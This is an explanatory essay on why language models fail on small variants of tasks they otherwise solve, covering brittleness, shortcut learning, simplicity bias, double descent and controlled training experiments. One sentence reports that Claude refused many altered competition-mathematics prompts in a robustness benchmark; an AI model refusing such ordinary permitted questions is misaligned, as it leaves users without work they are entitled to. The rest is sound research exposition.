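# Why Language Models Fail on Small Variants of Tasks They Can Do, and What This Shows About Understanding

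## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models, and their makers usually advertise them by their scores on standard tests. Researchers have found that a model can answer a test question correctly and then fail on one that looks almost the same. Some conclude that the model never understood the task and had instead learned surface patterns that happen to accompany right answers. Whether that follows depends on what the tester changed, how the test was run, and how "understanding" is defined.

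### One question and four variants

Ten-year-olds get questions like this at school: "Maya packs 6 boxes with 12 candles in each. She sells 27 of the candles at a market. How many does she have left?" The answer is 6 × 12 − 27 = 45. A variant is a question made by slightly changing another question. Here are four variants of Maya's.

| Change | Altered text | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| New names | Tomasz packs the boxes, and they hold jars | 45 |
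| New numbers | 8 boxes with 15 candles in each; she sells 34 | 86 |
| Irrelevant clause | "Nine of the candles are slightly shorter than the rest" | 45 |
| Changed premise | "At a market she offers 27 of the candles for sale, and nobody buys any" | 72 |

A child who understands the original problem will hardly notice the new names. With new numbers she follows the same two steps, though she may make a slip because 8 × 15 is a little harder than 6 × 12. When she reads that some candles are short, she sees that they are still candles and leaves the nine out of the calculation. The changed premise is the hardest for her, because she has to notice that Maya still has all her candles and drop the subtraction, even though the text still contains a market, a 27 and the word "left".

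Testers sort such changes in more than one way. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced a method called CheckList for testing language software, separates invariance tests, where the answer must stay the same, from directional expectation tests, where it must change in a known way. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls a change simple if the original method still works and hard if it does not. By this definition, changing the names or numbers in Maya's question is simple, and only changing the premise is hard. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, adds questions that have no answer. If the 12 were deleted from Maya's question, for example, the right response would be to point out that something is missing. A survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, lists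 similar tests for programming questions, which rename a function or swap the two branches of an if-statement.

### How a model learns and how it gets a score

Training begins with a very large body of text. As The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes it, the model receives a sequence with the last word missing and outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. A separate program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, to make the actual next word more probable. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion parameters. Training on a text w₁, w₂, … lowers the sum of −log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁), a penalty that is larger when the model gave the actual word a lower probability.

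This produces a program that continues text but is not yet suited to answering questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower selection of material, such as conversations, instructions and computer code. Workers also compare several responses to the same prompt and pick the best, and developers use those choices in further training.

Reasoning models, of which OpenAI's o1 (2024) was the first, go through another stage of training, in which they learn to write out intermediate steps before answering. This stage relies largely on reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and the training program strengthens whatever led to rewarded ones. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) explains that mathematics and programming suit this method well because a computer can check the result, for example by running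 the code.

All of these signals are based on the model's output. Two internal methods that produce the same output therefore get the same score, even if one uses the quantities in the question and the other relies on familiar phrasing. For this reason, many researchers expect models to learn unreliable methods along with reliable ones, although this does not show how often they do.

Developers then measure the result and compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. One of the most common is GSM8K, which has more than eight thousand school-level word problems. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses a typical procedure. A fixed instruction tells the model to solve the problem and put its answer after a marker, and a program compares that answer with the correct one. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. To study variants, the researchers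 give the model both the original problem and its variant, and count a "flip" when it answers only the original correctly. Others compare the accuracies on the two versions and report the difference in percentage points, so a fall from 90% to 80% is 10 points.

### Three claims in one

"Models fail on small variants because they don't really understand" combines three claims. The brittleness claim, which is about behaviour, is that accuracy falls markedly on variants that are no harder than the original. Song and colleagues treat this as a distinct type of failure, in which performance appears adequate but turns out to be unstable.

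The cause claim is that models are brittle because they have learned inessential features. These are properties of the input that go with the right answer in the training data but do not make it right. The word "left" could be one, since school questions that end in "have left" usually call for subtraction. The core feature, which determines the answer in every version, is whether any candles went away. In a clear case from image recognition, described in The Yale Review, a network classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. That accuracy hid the fact that a ruler in the picture made the network more likely to choose "malignant", because doctors' images of malignant lesions often included one.

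The understanding claim goes further and holds that such failures reveal the lack of a core understanding of the task.

Each of these can be true without the next. A model may be brittle for some reason other than reliance on inessential features. Swapped letters, for example, can garble a question before any arithmetic begins. Reliance on an inessential feature need not rule out understanding, since a hurried adult who knows what subtraction is may still subtract at the sight of "left". *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* argues on similar grounds that a much-publicised paper on the failures of language models did not support its talk of "fundamental limitations". Robust performance doesn't establish understanding either, since a pocket calculator gets every version of 72 − 27 right. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the wider dispute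 to old disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, which would explain why new test results seldom end it.

### Fodor's statement of the whole claim

In *Line Goes Up?* (February 2025), James Fodor, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, combines the three claims in a single argument. He begins with benchmark scores. Published test questions end up in the data used to train later models, a problem called contamination. Fodor holds that this distorts scores even when a model has not memorized the answers, because the model learns the test's statistical patterns from example problems. Developers also choose designs and training data with benchmark results in mind, so the scores stop being a good measure of ability. He cites a science benchmark on which GPT-4 scored 65% on public physics questions and 26% on freshly generated ones. The same gap could appear if the generated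 questions were harder.

Fodor next questions what the tests measure. People need intelligence to play chess, but chess programs play without it, or at least without general intelligence. A test that requires insight from a person may therefore require something else from a machine, and Fodor complains that people who build benchmarks rarely check whether it does.

Paraphrasing changed between 20% and 40% of ChatGPT's answers to various questions about facts and sentence meaning. GPT-4 scored nearly 100% on some of the five versions of a puzzle about other people's false beliefs and zero on two others. Changing the names and values in arithmetic questions, or adding an irrelevant clause, also made models less accurate. Fodor infers from this brittleness that models pick up superficial rules of thumb and miss the underlying structure of the problem, and then that they "do not truly understand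 the meaning" of language as a human would. Fodor makes this argument in a few sentences and gives the least support for the last step, from the cause of the brittleness to a lack of understanding.

He doubted that reasoning models would avoid the same problem. Companies had published little about how these models worked, but he inferred that the models generate many candidate chains of steps and choose among them using learned rules of thumb. He saw nothing in that process to ensure that a model learns a problem's structure rather than what a good solution looks like. He also cited two experiments on the reasoning steps that models write out. In one, researchers inserted a mistake near the start of a model's reasoning, and on seven of eight tasks the model still gave the same answer more than 60% of the time. In the other, a model scored 95% with its steps and 94% with meaningless filler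 in their place. Both experiments predate the first reasoning models, and he conceded that the new models were too recent to have been seriously evaluated.

Later evaluations have had mixed results. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed one condition in simple puzzles, such as making two cars drive apart instead of towards each other. OpenAI's o1 fell from 86% to 30% and DeepSeek-R1 from 86% to 23%, and models that wrote long chains of steps did no better on the altered puzzles than models that didn't. This is close to what Fodor predicted. The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 mechanical alterations to the text of competition mathematics questions. The leading models mostly stayed accurate, apart from Claude, which refused many of the altered prompts, while reasoning models with publicly released parameters lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average.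 However, altering the text tests something different from changing a premise. Golsefid tested both sorts of change on four models and found the stronger ones steady under rewording and reformatting. All four did badly on questions with an impossible premise, where they computed an answer instead of objecting.

None of those four was a leading model by August 2026, when her study appeared. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that some well-known negative results came from a training quirk that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have. He has an obvious interest in the matter, but the researchers interviewed, including sceptics, accepted that findings on older or smaller models may not apply to the newest ones. According to the same article, an OpenAI reasoning model solved an open mathematical problem in May 2026. Simple contamination cannot explain that result, because there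 was no published solution to memorise. A model that can solve such a problem could still fail the question about Maya's unsold candles.

### What else could explain a fall in accuracy

Suppose a model gets Maya's original question right but does worse on the variants. This could have at least six explanations, and several may apply at once.

The model may have memorised the question. In that case, changing even the names or numbers should lower its score, most of all on questions that were in its training data. Huang and colleagues could check this because their source benchmark has a training part, which developers are free to use, and a part reserved for testing. MetaMath, a small mathematics model, scored 32% on original questions from the training part and 7% on their simple variants. On the test part, it scored 5% on the originals and 8% on the simple variants. Memorisation explains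 that pattern well, but most larger models' scores fell only slightly on simple variants.

A model that relies on inessential features should make different errors. New names and numbers should do little harm, but when a premise changes, the model should give the answer to the old question. For example, a model that relies on the word "left" will say 45 even when Maya has sold nothing. Huang and colleagues read through 20 failures per model and estimated that errors of this kind made up roughly 40% of o1-mini's mistakes and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. These estimates are rough because they rest on so few cases, and they leave most of the mistakes needing another explanation.

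A variant may just be harder than the original. Song and colleagues note that accuracy in arithmetic drops quickly as the numbers grow, so a tester who replaces 12 with 1,847 also makes the question harder. Changing the premises can do the same, and Huang and colleagues say that their hard variants need more advanced methods. A drop in accuracy on such questions isn't brittleness as defined above.

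The variant may also be faulty, because a sentence is ambiguous or the answer key is wrong. Golsefid screened her variants with automatic checks, including a language model acting as judge, and Yan and colleagues had human moderators examine every pair. More subtly, an odd condition can look like a typing error, which a helpful reader would silently correct. Yan and colleagues tested for this by telling the models that the problems were correct as written and should be taken literally. The average gap between scores on the original and altered puzzles shrank from 52 points to 47, and o1's score on the altered ones rose from 30% to 41%. Silent correction therefore explains part of the fall in scores, but only a small part for most models.

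Models usually pick each word by a weighted random draw, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. If a model is right with probability p whatever the wording, a comparison with one run per version will show a right answer turning wrong in p(1 − p) of cases. At p = 0.8, that is 16% of questions, even though the wording has no effect. As many questions go from wrong to right, so overall accuracy stays about the same. A fall in accuracy across many questions is therefore better evidence of brittleness than a count of flips. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that 15% to 30% of questions drew two or more different answers across paraphrases. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how often the answer changes when the wording stays the same.

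Repeated runs supply that baseline. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) tests each model on the same multiple-choice questions ten times at each of three levels of randomness. *BrainBench* (2026) separates accuracy over ten runs from consistency, the share of questions that a model gets right all ten times, and gives the example of a model with 80% accuracy and 50% consistency. That model gets half of the questions right every time and averages about 60% on the rest.

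Finally, a model may have an ability without using it. Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it does under particular test conditions. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o answered 42% of a sample of 100 GSM8K questions correctly when it had to reply at once, and 90% when it could write out its steps. The lower figure alone would badly understate the model's ability. But writing out its steps did not make the model robust to typing errors, since swapped letters still lowered its score from 90% to 70%.

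## Theory: why accurate predictors can rest on inessential features

People often call a model that fails on small variants "overfitted", which is a broader use of the word than in statistics. A model can pass the usual tests for overfitting and still rely on an inessential feature. The standard remedies for overfitting, a smaller model or more data of the same kind, may not remove that reliance.

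### Overfitting and the cost of extra parameters

Suppose a shopkeeper records the temperature and her ice cream sales on 200 days and wants a curve that predicts sales from temperature. The training error is the curve's average error on those 200 days. The test error is its average error on new days at the same shop, in the same climate. If a straight line is too stiff to follow the real pattern, both errors are high. A very flexible curve can bend to fit every unusual day, such as a 24-degree day when a school trip came in. That lowers the training error but raises the test error, because the school trip won't come back every time it is 24 degrees.

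As a model becomes more flexible, its training error keeps falling, while its test error falls at first and then rises, forming a U-shaped curve. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a standard textbook's conclusion that a model with no training error will typically predict badly on new data.

Statisticians have formulas that charge a model for its flexibility. One of the best known is the Akaike information criterion:

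AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters fitted to the data, and L is the likelihood, the probability (or probability density) that the fitted model assigns to the data. A lower AIC is better. The shopkeeper's straight line has three parameters: its slope, its height and the size of the random scatter around it. If its ln L is −50, its AIC is 6 + 100 = 106. A polynomial of degree 18 has 20 parameters and follows the 200 days more closely. If its ln L is −40, its AIC is 40 + 80 = 120. The straight line should therefore predict new days better, although it fits the old ones worse.

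The penalty is justified because, in large samples, a model's ln L on the data used to fit it exceeds its expected ln L on the same amount of new data by about one unit per parameter. After that correction, the two models score −53 and −60. The polynomial's 17 extra parameters needed to raise ln L by more than 17 to improve the corrected score, but they raised it by 10.

The philosophers Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions*, used this result, which Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973, to explain why simplicity matters in science. On the traditional view, data can't determine what form a curve should take, so a scientist has to fall back on prior probabilities, background theory or a taste for simple curves. Forster and Sober replied that she can use the data to estimate how accurately each form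 of curve will predict. Simplicity improves predictions because every extra parameter is another chance to fit noise. But Akaike's estimate is about new data from the same source, so the shopkeeper couldn't use it to judge how well her line would predict if she moved the shop to a ski resort.

### Why the textbook curve doesn't settle the matter for large networks

AIC assumes many more observations than parameters. Neural networks often have more parameters than observations, and they don't follow the U-shaped curve. In a well-known experiment, researchers trained image-recognition networks on photographs with random labels. The networks fitted the labels perfectly, so they were flexible enough to memorise noise. Yet networks of the same kind, when trained on the true labels, classified new photographs well. Researchers call this benign overfitting.

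Belkin and colleagues extended the U-shaped curve to cover such cases. They trained a simple type of network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and varied its number of parameters. Up to 10,000 parameters, the test error followed the familiar U. At 10,000, the network had just enough parameters to fit every training image, and its predictions on new images were worthless. With still more parameters, the test error fell again, to below the bottom of the U. This pattern is called double descent. They also found it in ordinary two-layer networks and in random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

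In their explanation, a model just large enough to fit the training data exactly can do so in almost only one way, with a curve that swings wildly between the data points. A larger model can fit the data exactly in many ways, and the training method selects a smooth one. In a small demonstration with ten data points, a model with 40 features needed coefficients with an overall size of about 695, while one with 4,000 features needed only about 159 and produced a visibly smoother curve.

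Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this is peculiar to neural networks. His main example is a polynomial with a penalty that grows with each power of x:

loss = (misfit to the data) + Σⱼ γʲ wⱼ², with γ > 1

In this formula wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. The curve can use x¹⁵ if fitting the data requires it, but the penalty is much larger for x¹⁵ than for x. When the points lie on a straight line, that line is the good fit with the smallest penalty. Wilson compared a penalised polynomial of degree 15 with ordinary polynomials of degree 2 and degree 15, on simple and complicated data and with small and large samples. The penalised one did as well as the others or better in every case. He calls this kind of built-in preference a soft inductive bias, because it favours some solutions without forbidding any.

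It also has a mathematical guarantee behind it. Take a trained classifier h that an engineer can compress into a file of C bits, and n independent training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a classifier that compresses to 10,000 bits has a test error at most 26 percentage points above its training error. If it compresses to 1,000 bits, the limit is 8 points, even if the uncompressed network has a billion parameters. Wilson cites a tighter version of this bound that guarantees an error of at most 16.6% for a network with millions of parameters on a standard set of small photographs. He also reports that, after training, larger networks often compress to smaller files than small networks do.

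Researchers disagree about where the preference for simple solutions comes from. According to *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), the common belief is that it comes from the training algorithm, but identifying exactly which kind of complexity the algorithm keeps low remains a "challenging puzzle". Wilson thinks the algorithm matters less. He cites experiments in which researchers drew parameter settings at random until one fit the training data, and the resulting networks still performed competitively on new examples. He attributes the preference to simple solutions vastly outnumbering bad ones in a large network, but describes why they do as an open question.

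Wilson notes that many language models aren't overparametrised, meaning that they don't have more parameters than training data. Belkin and colleagues similarly calculate that a network would need about a billion parameters to exactly fit a collection of about a million photographs in a thousand categories. Many networks for that task are smaller, and the old U-shaped curve still applies to them. Double descent therefore doesn't rule out overfitting in language models, but it does show that a large number of parameters is poor evidence of it.

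Like AIC, the compression guarantee covers only new examples from the same source as the training examples, because "test error" in the formula means error on such examples.

### A cue that matches the answer 95% of the time

In a large hypothetical set of short stories about Maya, each story is followed by the question of whether she ends up with fewer candles than she had. Half the answers are yes. In 95% of the stories, the word "left" appears when the answer is yes and is absent when it is no. Four learners train on some of these stories and then take two tests, one with new stories from the same set and one with stories in which the word is unrelated to the answer.

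| What the learner does | Training stories | New stories, same set | Stories where the cue is unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises the training stories and guesses otherwise | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Looks only for "left" | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Looks for "left" and memorises the exceptions | 100% | 95% | 50% |
| Works out whether any candles went away | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The memoriser's drop from 100% to 50% on new stories shows that it overfits. The learner that looks only for "left" doesn't overfit, because it scores exactly as well on new stories as on old ones. It also does well by every other measure described so far, since its rule has few parameters and compresses to almost nothing. But it fails as soon as the word stops predicting the answer. Such a change between training and test examples is called a distribution shift.

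Developers usually check a model on held-out questions, which they set aside from the same collection before training. In this case, a held-out test of 1,000 stories contains about 50 in which the cue misleads. The cue-based learner gets all 50 wrong and the other 950 right, so it scores 95%. A test of 100,000 stories would only measure the same 95% more precisely. Scoring the misleading stories separately would reveal the fault, but a developer would have to suspect that the learner relies on the word "left" before she thought of doing that.

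The problem is worse if the cue matches the answer every time, because the held-out stories then contain no exceptions. The learner that looks for "left" and the one that follows the candles both score 100%, and the data don't determine which of them training will produce. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call it "underspecification" when several predictors do equally well on held-out data but would behave differently elsewhere. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) proves that, for questions about cause and effect, rewarding right answers doesn't determine which predictor training will produce either.

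The literature usually calls a feature like the word "left" a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) made the term popular and defines a shortcut by its behaviour, as something that gives high accuracy on data from the same source as the training data but fails under distribution shift. One example is an image-recognition network that relies on texture where people rely on shape, and so mistakes a hairless cat for an elephant.

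Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, tried to define shortcuts exactly. They call a feature core if it takes the same value on two inputs exactly when those inputs have the same right answer. One feature is a shortcut relative to another if, in cases where the two disagree, the model's mistakes follow the first more than the second. They prove that any model with some right answers and some wrong ones has a shortcut relative to the core feature. Even a model that errs at random would qualify, so saying that a model "uses shortcuts" in this sense adds nothing to saying that it makes mistakes. To explain the mistakes, one has to name the feature and show that changing it changes the model's answer.

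### Why training picks up the simple cue

In the stories about Maya, the core feature gives 100% accuracy and the cue only 95%. Rewarding accuracy should favour the core feature, so something else must be leading training towards the cue. The usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple solutions before complicated ones.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, use swans and bears to illustrate how an accurate predictor can rely on an inessential feature. A program that looks only at colour tells white swans from bears almost every time but fails on polar bears. Shape would work for all of them but is harder to compute. To test what networks do with such a choice, they built artificial data and measured each feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the two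 classes as well as that feature allows. Each example contained 50 numbers. One was positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut separated them. Each of the other 49 was harder to use, because the two classes alternated in five bands and a boundary needed four cuts. Any one of the 50 was enough to classify every example correctly.

The researchers then tested which numbers a trained network was using. When they shuffled the simple number at random across examples and left everything else in place, the network did no better than a coin toss. When they shuffled all the complicated numbers and left the simple one alone, its performance didn't change. The network was relying on one feature and ignoring 49 others that would have worked equally well. It could have learned the bands, since networks learn such features quickly when no simpler one is available.

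They got the same result with pictures. Each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle, with zeros always above cars and ones always above trucks. The networks classified the pictures using only the digit.

In another version of the experiment, which resembles the stories about Maya, Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple number so that the best possible rule based on it was right 95% of the time. A rule based on any one of the banded numbers could still be right 100% of the time, but the networks still relied on the simple number. Simplicity bias can thus reduce accuracy even on new examples from the same source. Two common remedies, combining several networks and training on deliberately altered inputs, did not remove the bias.

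The researchers designed the data for all these experiments to contain one very simple feature and many harder ones, and they only conjecture that the results hold more widely. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the early demonstrations used partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a "feature". They supply a definition and proofs for networks with a single hidden layer. Researchers had mostly praised simplicity bias as a form of Occam's razor that helps networks predict new examples, but *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) points out that it can also make them depend on misleading correlations. The study also found harm without any obvious shortcut in the data, when one group of examples was more complex for the network than another.

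### A proof for the XOR problem

Experiments of this kind show that training favours a simple cue, but they do not show how this happens. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow the process from start to finish in a small network.

XOR, short for "exclusive or", describes how a staircase lamp with a switch at each end works. The lamp is on when the switches are in different positions and off when they match. An observer who sees only one switch learns nothing about whether the lamp is on. Suppose the observer can also see whether anyone is on the stairs, and the lamp is usually on when someone is there and off when no one is. In the mathematical version, every input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The right answer is −x₁x₂, so it depends only on the first two numbers. The third number, x₃, equals the answer except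 in a share λ of cases, and the remaining numbers are set by coin tosses.

The network has two layers. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds up the results, and passes on the sum if it is positive. An output weight then makes the neuron count towards "on" or "off". The network learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which takes a batch of examples, calculates which small change in each weight would reduce the loss, makes those changes, and repeats with a new batch.

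In a very short first phase, each neuron's weight on x₃ takes the same sign as its output weight. A neuron that pushes the output towards "on" now responds when someone is on the stairs, so it is already useful.

The weight on x₃ then grows exponentially, because each step adds an amount proportional to its current size. The neurons' response to the two switches grows at a similar rate, but it starts smaller by a factor of roughly √d, which is 10 for inputs of 100 numbers. A neuron gets a consistent push from x₃ in every batch, whereas the switches help only in combination, and the push towards that combination is tiny while the neuron hardly responds to it. By the end of this phase, the network gives whatever answer x₃ indicates.

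Most of the training comes after that. An example affects the weights less when the network already gets it right by a wide margin. Under the loss function used here, its influence is 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the margin. This is about 0.27 at a margin of 1 and below 0.01 at a margin of 5. The many examples in which x₃ matches the answer soon reach wide margins and almost stop contributing, although they could have taught the network about the switches as well. The exceptions still have a strong influence, but there are too few of them. The large weight on x₃ now also suppresses the growth of the XOR response, which was already slow.

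As d increases, the network's accuracy approaches 100% where x₃ matches the answer and 0% where it doesn't. It has enough training examples that it would learn XOR if x₃ carried no information, so the cue, rather than a lack of capacity or data, keeps it from learning the core feature.

The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero faster than 1/log d as the inputs get longer, which limits how far it applies to the 95% example. If the share stays at 5%, the exceptions eventually matter. Once the matching examples produce almost no error, the errors on the exceptions outweigh theirs, and the weight on x₃ starts to shrink. In one simulation with 100 inputs and 10% exceptions, the response to XOR remained suppressed. With a larger share, some neurons began to respond to XOR after about 500 steps, and the network ended up with separate groups of neurons for the cue and for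 XOR, never entirely losing the cue.

LaBonte and Muthukumar also work out an idealised case with one neuron, in which the response to XOR grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the share of exceptions. The rate is 0.28 when 5% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so the core feature takes about three times as long to catch up in the second case. On this account, whether a model avoids relying on the inessential feature depends on how many counterexamples its training data contains and how long it has to learn from them.

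The proof covers only two-layer networks with inputs of +1 and −1, one core feature and one cue, whereas a language model has many layers and learns from many features at once. Li and colleagues also reach a conclusion that seems to contradict the proof. In their analysis, SGD with small batches favours the core feature, while training on the whole data set at every step favours the shortcut. Different assumptions may explain part of the conflict. The XOR proof requires very few exceptions and large batches, which average out most of the randomness of SGD. Li and colleagues assume that the network already contains separate parts for the two features, which leaves out the stage at which the XOR network goes wrong.

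The studies agree that networks learn simple cues first. When Li and colleagues trained a network on coloured digits, it learned the colour quickly, and the digit became dominant only later. The early advantage of simple cues is therefore better established than their continued dominance at the end of training, which depends on the data and the training method.

### Is accuracy bought with complexity?

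Simplicity bias leads the networks in these experiments to rely on a cue because it is simple. This weakens a criticism sometimes made of neural networks, that their complexity alone explains both why they predict well and why they fail on variants. But "complex" can mean more than one thing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* lists several senses of simplicity, including having fewer adjustable parameters and giving a more unified explanation.

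These failures are mostly not caused by models having too many parameters. The number of parameters is a poor measure of how complex a trained network's behaviour is, and larger networks may well settle on simpler solutions. Excess flexibility would also make a model score better on its training questions than on new questions of the same kind. Such gaps do exist, as MetaMath's scores showed, and they are a good reason to suspect memorisation in a particular model. But excess flexibility doesn't explain why a model does well on new questions from the usual source and badly when a premise changes, because a learner with a single parameter, the weight it gives to the word "left", would do the same.

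The charge is stronger if it means that a model uses many unconnected rules where one would do. Each cue may be simple, and training may pick up cue after cue because each one raises accuracy a little. The collection could then be far longer than the core rule, which covers every case. A model could therefore be biased towards simplicity at every step of training and still end up complicated. Neither AIC nor a held-out test would necessarily count against it, because such a model can predict very well as long as the questions keep coming from the same source.

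Whether the patchwork is shorter than the core rule depends on the number of questions, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the cue gets 5% of the answers wrong, and the core rule takes 5,000 bits more to write down than the cue does. Recording which answers are wrong takes about 0.29 bits per question. The cue and a list of its exceptions are therefore much shorter than the core rule for 1,000 questions, but longer beyond about 17,500. A learner that always found the shortest complete description of its data would give up the cue once it had seen enough exceptions. Wilson's evidence that larger networks favour compressible solutions gives some reason to expect large models to move in that direction.

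The XOR result is a reason for doubt, because gradient descent strengthens whatever reduces the loss now and doesn't compare complete descriptions. A cue that the network has already learned can delay its learning of the core feature for a long time. If the cue has no exceptions in the training data, relying on it doesn't raise the training loss, however much data there is. Researchers could find out how often language models end up with a patchwork by running experiments in which they control the training data, and by studying the rules that networks actually contain.

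## Experiments in which the training data are known

Companies rarely publish the text they train their models on, so when one of these models fails on a variant of a familiar question, outsiders can't tell whether its training data included similar variants. Researchers who train a model themselves know which examples are in its training data, and they can use a program to generate new examples with correct answers. They can also change one property of the training data and leave the rest alone. If a model relies on a cue, removing that cue from the data should change what it learns.

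The price is that the models are usually small and the tasks artificial.

### A logic task that BERT solved with the help of a cue

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained a model to decide whether a statement about a person follows from a list of facts and if-then rules. For example, suppose that Alice is kind, that she is tired if she is kind, and that she is late if she is both tired and rude. "Alice is tired" follows in one step, but "Alice is late" doesn't follow, because nothing establishes that she is rude. The problems used 5 to 30 adjectives and needed up to six steps.

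The researchers used BERT, a twelve-layer model that Google released in 2018. To check that it was large enough for the task, they first set its parameters by hand so that its layers applied the rules one round at a time. This version solved every problem of up to ten steps, so if a trained BERT failed, the reason could not be that the model was too small.

They then generated problems in two ways. In the rules-first method, they picked facts and rules at random and worked out what followed from them. In the answers-first method, they chose at random which statements would be true and then picked facts and rules to fit. Either method can produce any problem in the task. They generated 560,000 problems with each method and kept some of each set for testing.

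| Training problems | Test problems | No steps | Three steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules-first | Answers-first | 99.8% | 96.0% | 57.3% |
| Answers-first | Answers-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Answers-first | Rules-first | 97.3% | 54.2% | 69.2% |

Training on both kinds of problem together restored near-perfect scores on both. But when the researchers slightly adjusted the answers-first method so that true statements tended to have more alternative proofs, accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55.2%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

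Zhang and colleagues traced part of the failure to the number of rules in a problem. Adding a rule can complete a proof but never undo one, so a statement is more likely to follow when a problem has more rules. The answer was "true" for half of the rules-first problems with 38 rules and for 93% of those with 80. Answers-first problems show a similar tendency but in a different pattern, so a model that has learned one pattern will misjudge problems that follow the other.

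To test this explanation, the researchers built a rules-first collection in which the number of rules, up to 80, no longer predicted the answer. The original model's accuracy on six-step problems fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on this collection. A new model trained on it scored 68.1% on six-step answers-first problems, where the original had scored 57.3%. The number of rules therefore affected what BERT learned, but removing this cue recovered only about 11 of the 38 points lost.

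Other cues may account for much of the rest. The number of facts and the average length of the rules also predict the answer, and cues predict it better in combination. For one combination of all three cues, 99.1% of the answers were "true". To balance the answers for that combination alone, the researchers would have had to generate at least 56 times as many problems as they kept. They conclude that it isn't feasible to remove every such cue from the training data.

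Zhang and colleagues also conclude that BERT had not learned to reason, but their results don't require so strong a conclusion. The model trained on rules-first problems still scored 96% on three-step answers-first problems, so it may have learned a procedure that works for short deductions and relied on cues for longer ones. However, they point out that the model never reached 100%, even on the easy problems from its own training source.

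### Writing out the steps

BERT had to answer at once, whereas a model that writes out intermediate steps (chain-of-thought reasoning) only has to get one short step right at a time. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps with unfamiliar problems. They trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters from scratch, using only puzzles with two operations. "Replace" swaps each letter for the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and "move" takes the first letter to the end. Replacing and then moving turns APPL into NCCY and then CCYN.

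A model gave completely correct solutions 100% of the time on pairs of operations from its training data. A model trained on three of the four possible pairs and tested on the fourth got the intermediate string right every time, but the final answer right in only 0.01% of cases. One model trained only on "replace, then move" was told to replace the letters of the string HUSP twice. It replaced them correctly and then moved the first letter to the end.

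The theory of underspecification would predict such a failure. Suppose the training pairs are replace–replace, replace–move and move–replace. In these examples, "move" in first place is always followed by "replace". A model that has learned to follow "move" with "replace" gets every training example right, and so does a model that reads the second instruction. The two give different answers only on move–move. The experiment shows that training produced the first kind of model, even though the model wrote out its steps.

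Checking only the final answers can also miss a failure. A model trained on "replace, then move" and tested on "move, then replace" got every final answer right and every intermediate step wrong. It had applied the operations in the order it was trained on, and for these two operations either order gives the same result. In a further test with an operation that reverses the string, the order did matter, and a model trained on one order scored zero on the other.

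Changes in length also caused failures. A model trained on four-letter strings got every string of two, three, five or six letters wrong, and it sometimes gave a four-letter answer to a five-letter question. The researchers also fine-tuned two larger models that had already been trained on ordinary text, Meta's LLaMA3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. Both scored 100% on puzzles with two steps, as in the fine-tuning data, and almost zero on puzzles with one or three steps.

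To test changes of format, Zhao and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the question. At a noise level of 5%, LLaMA3-8B's accuracy fell from 100% to 32% and Qwen3-14B's to 10%. But some of these changes alter the problem itself. For example, deleting one of two instructions turns a two-step puzzle into a one-step puzzle.

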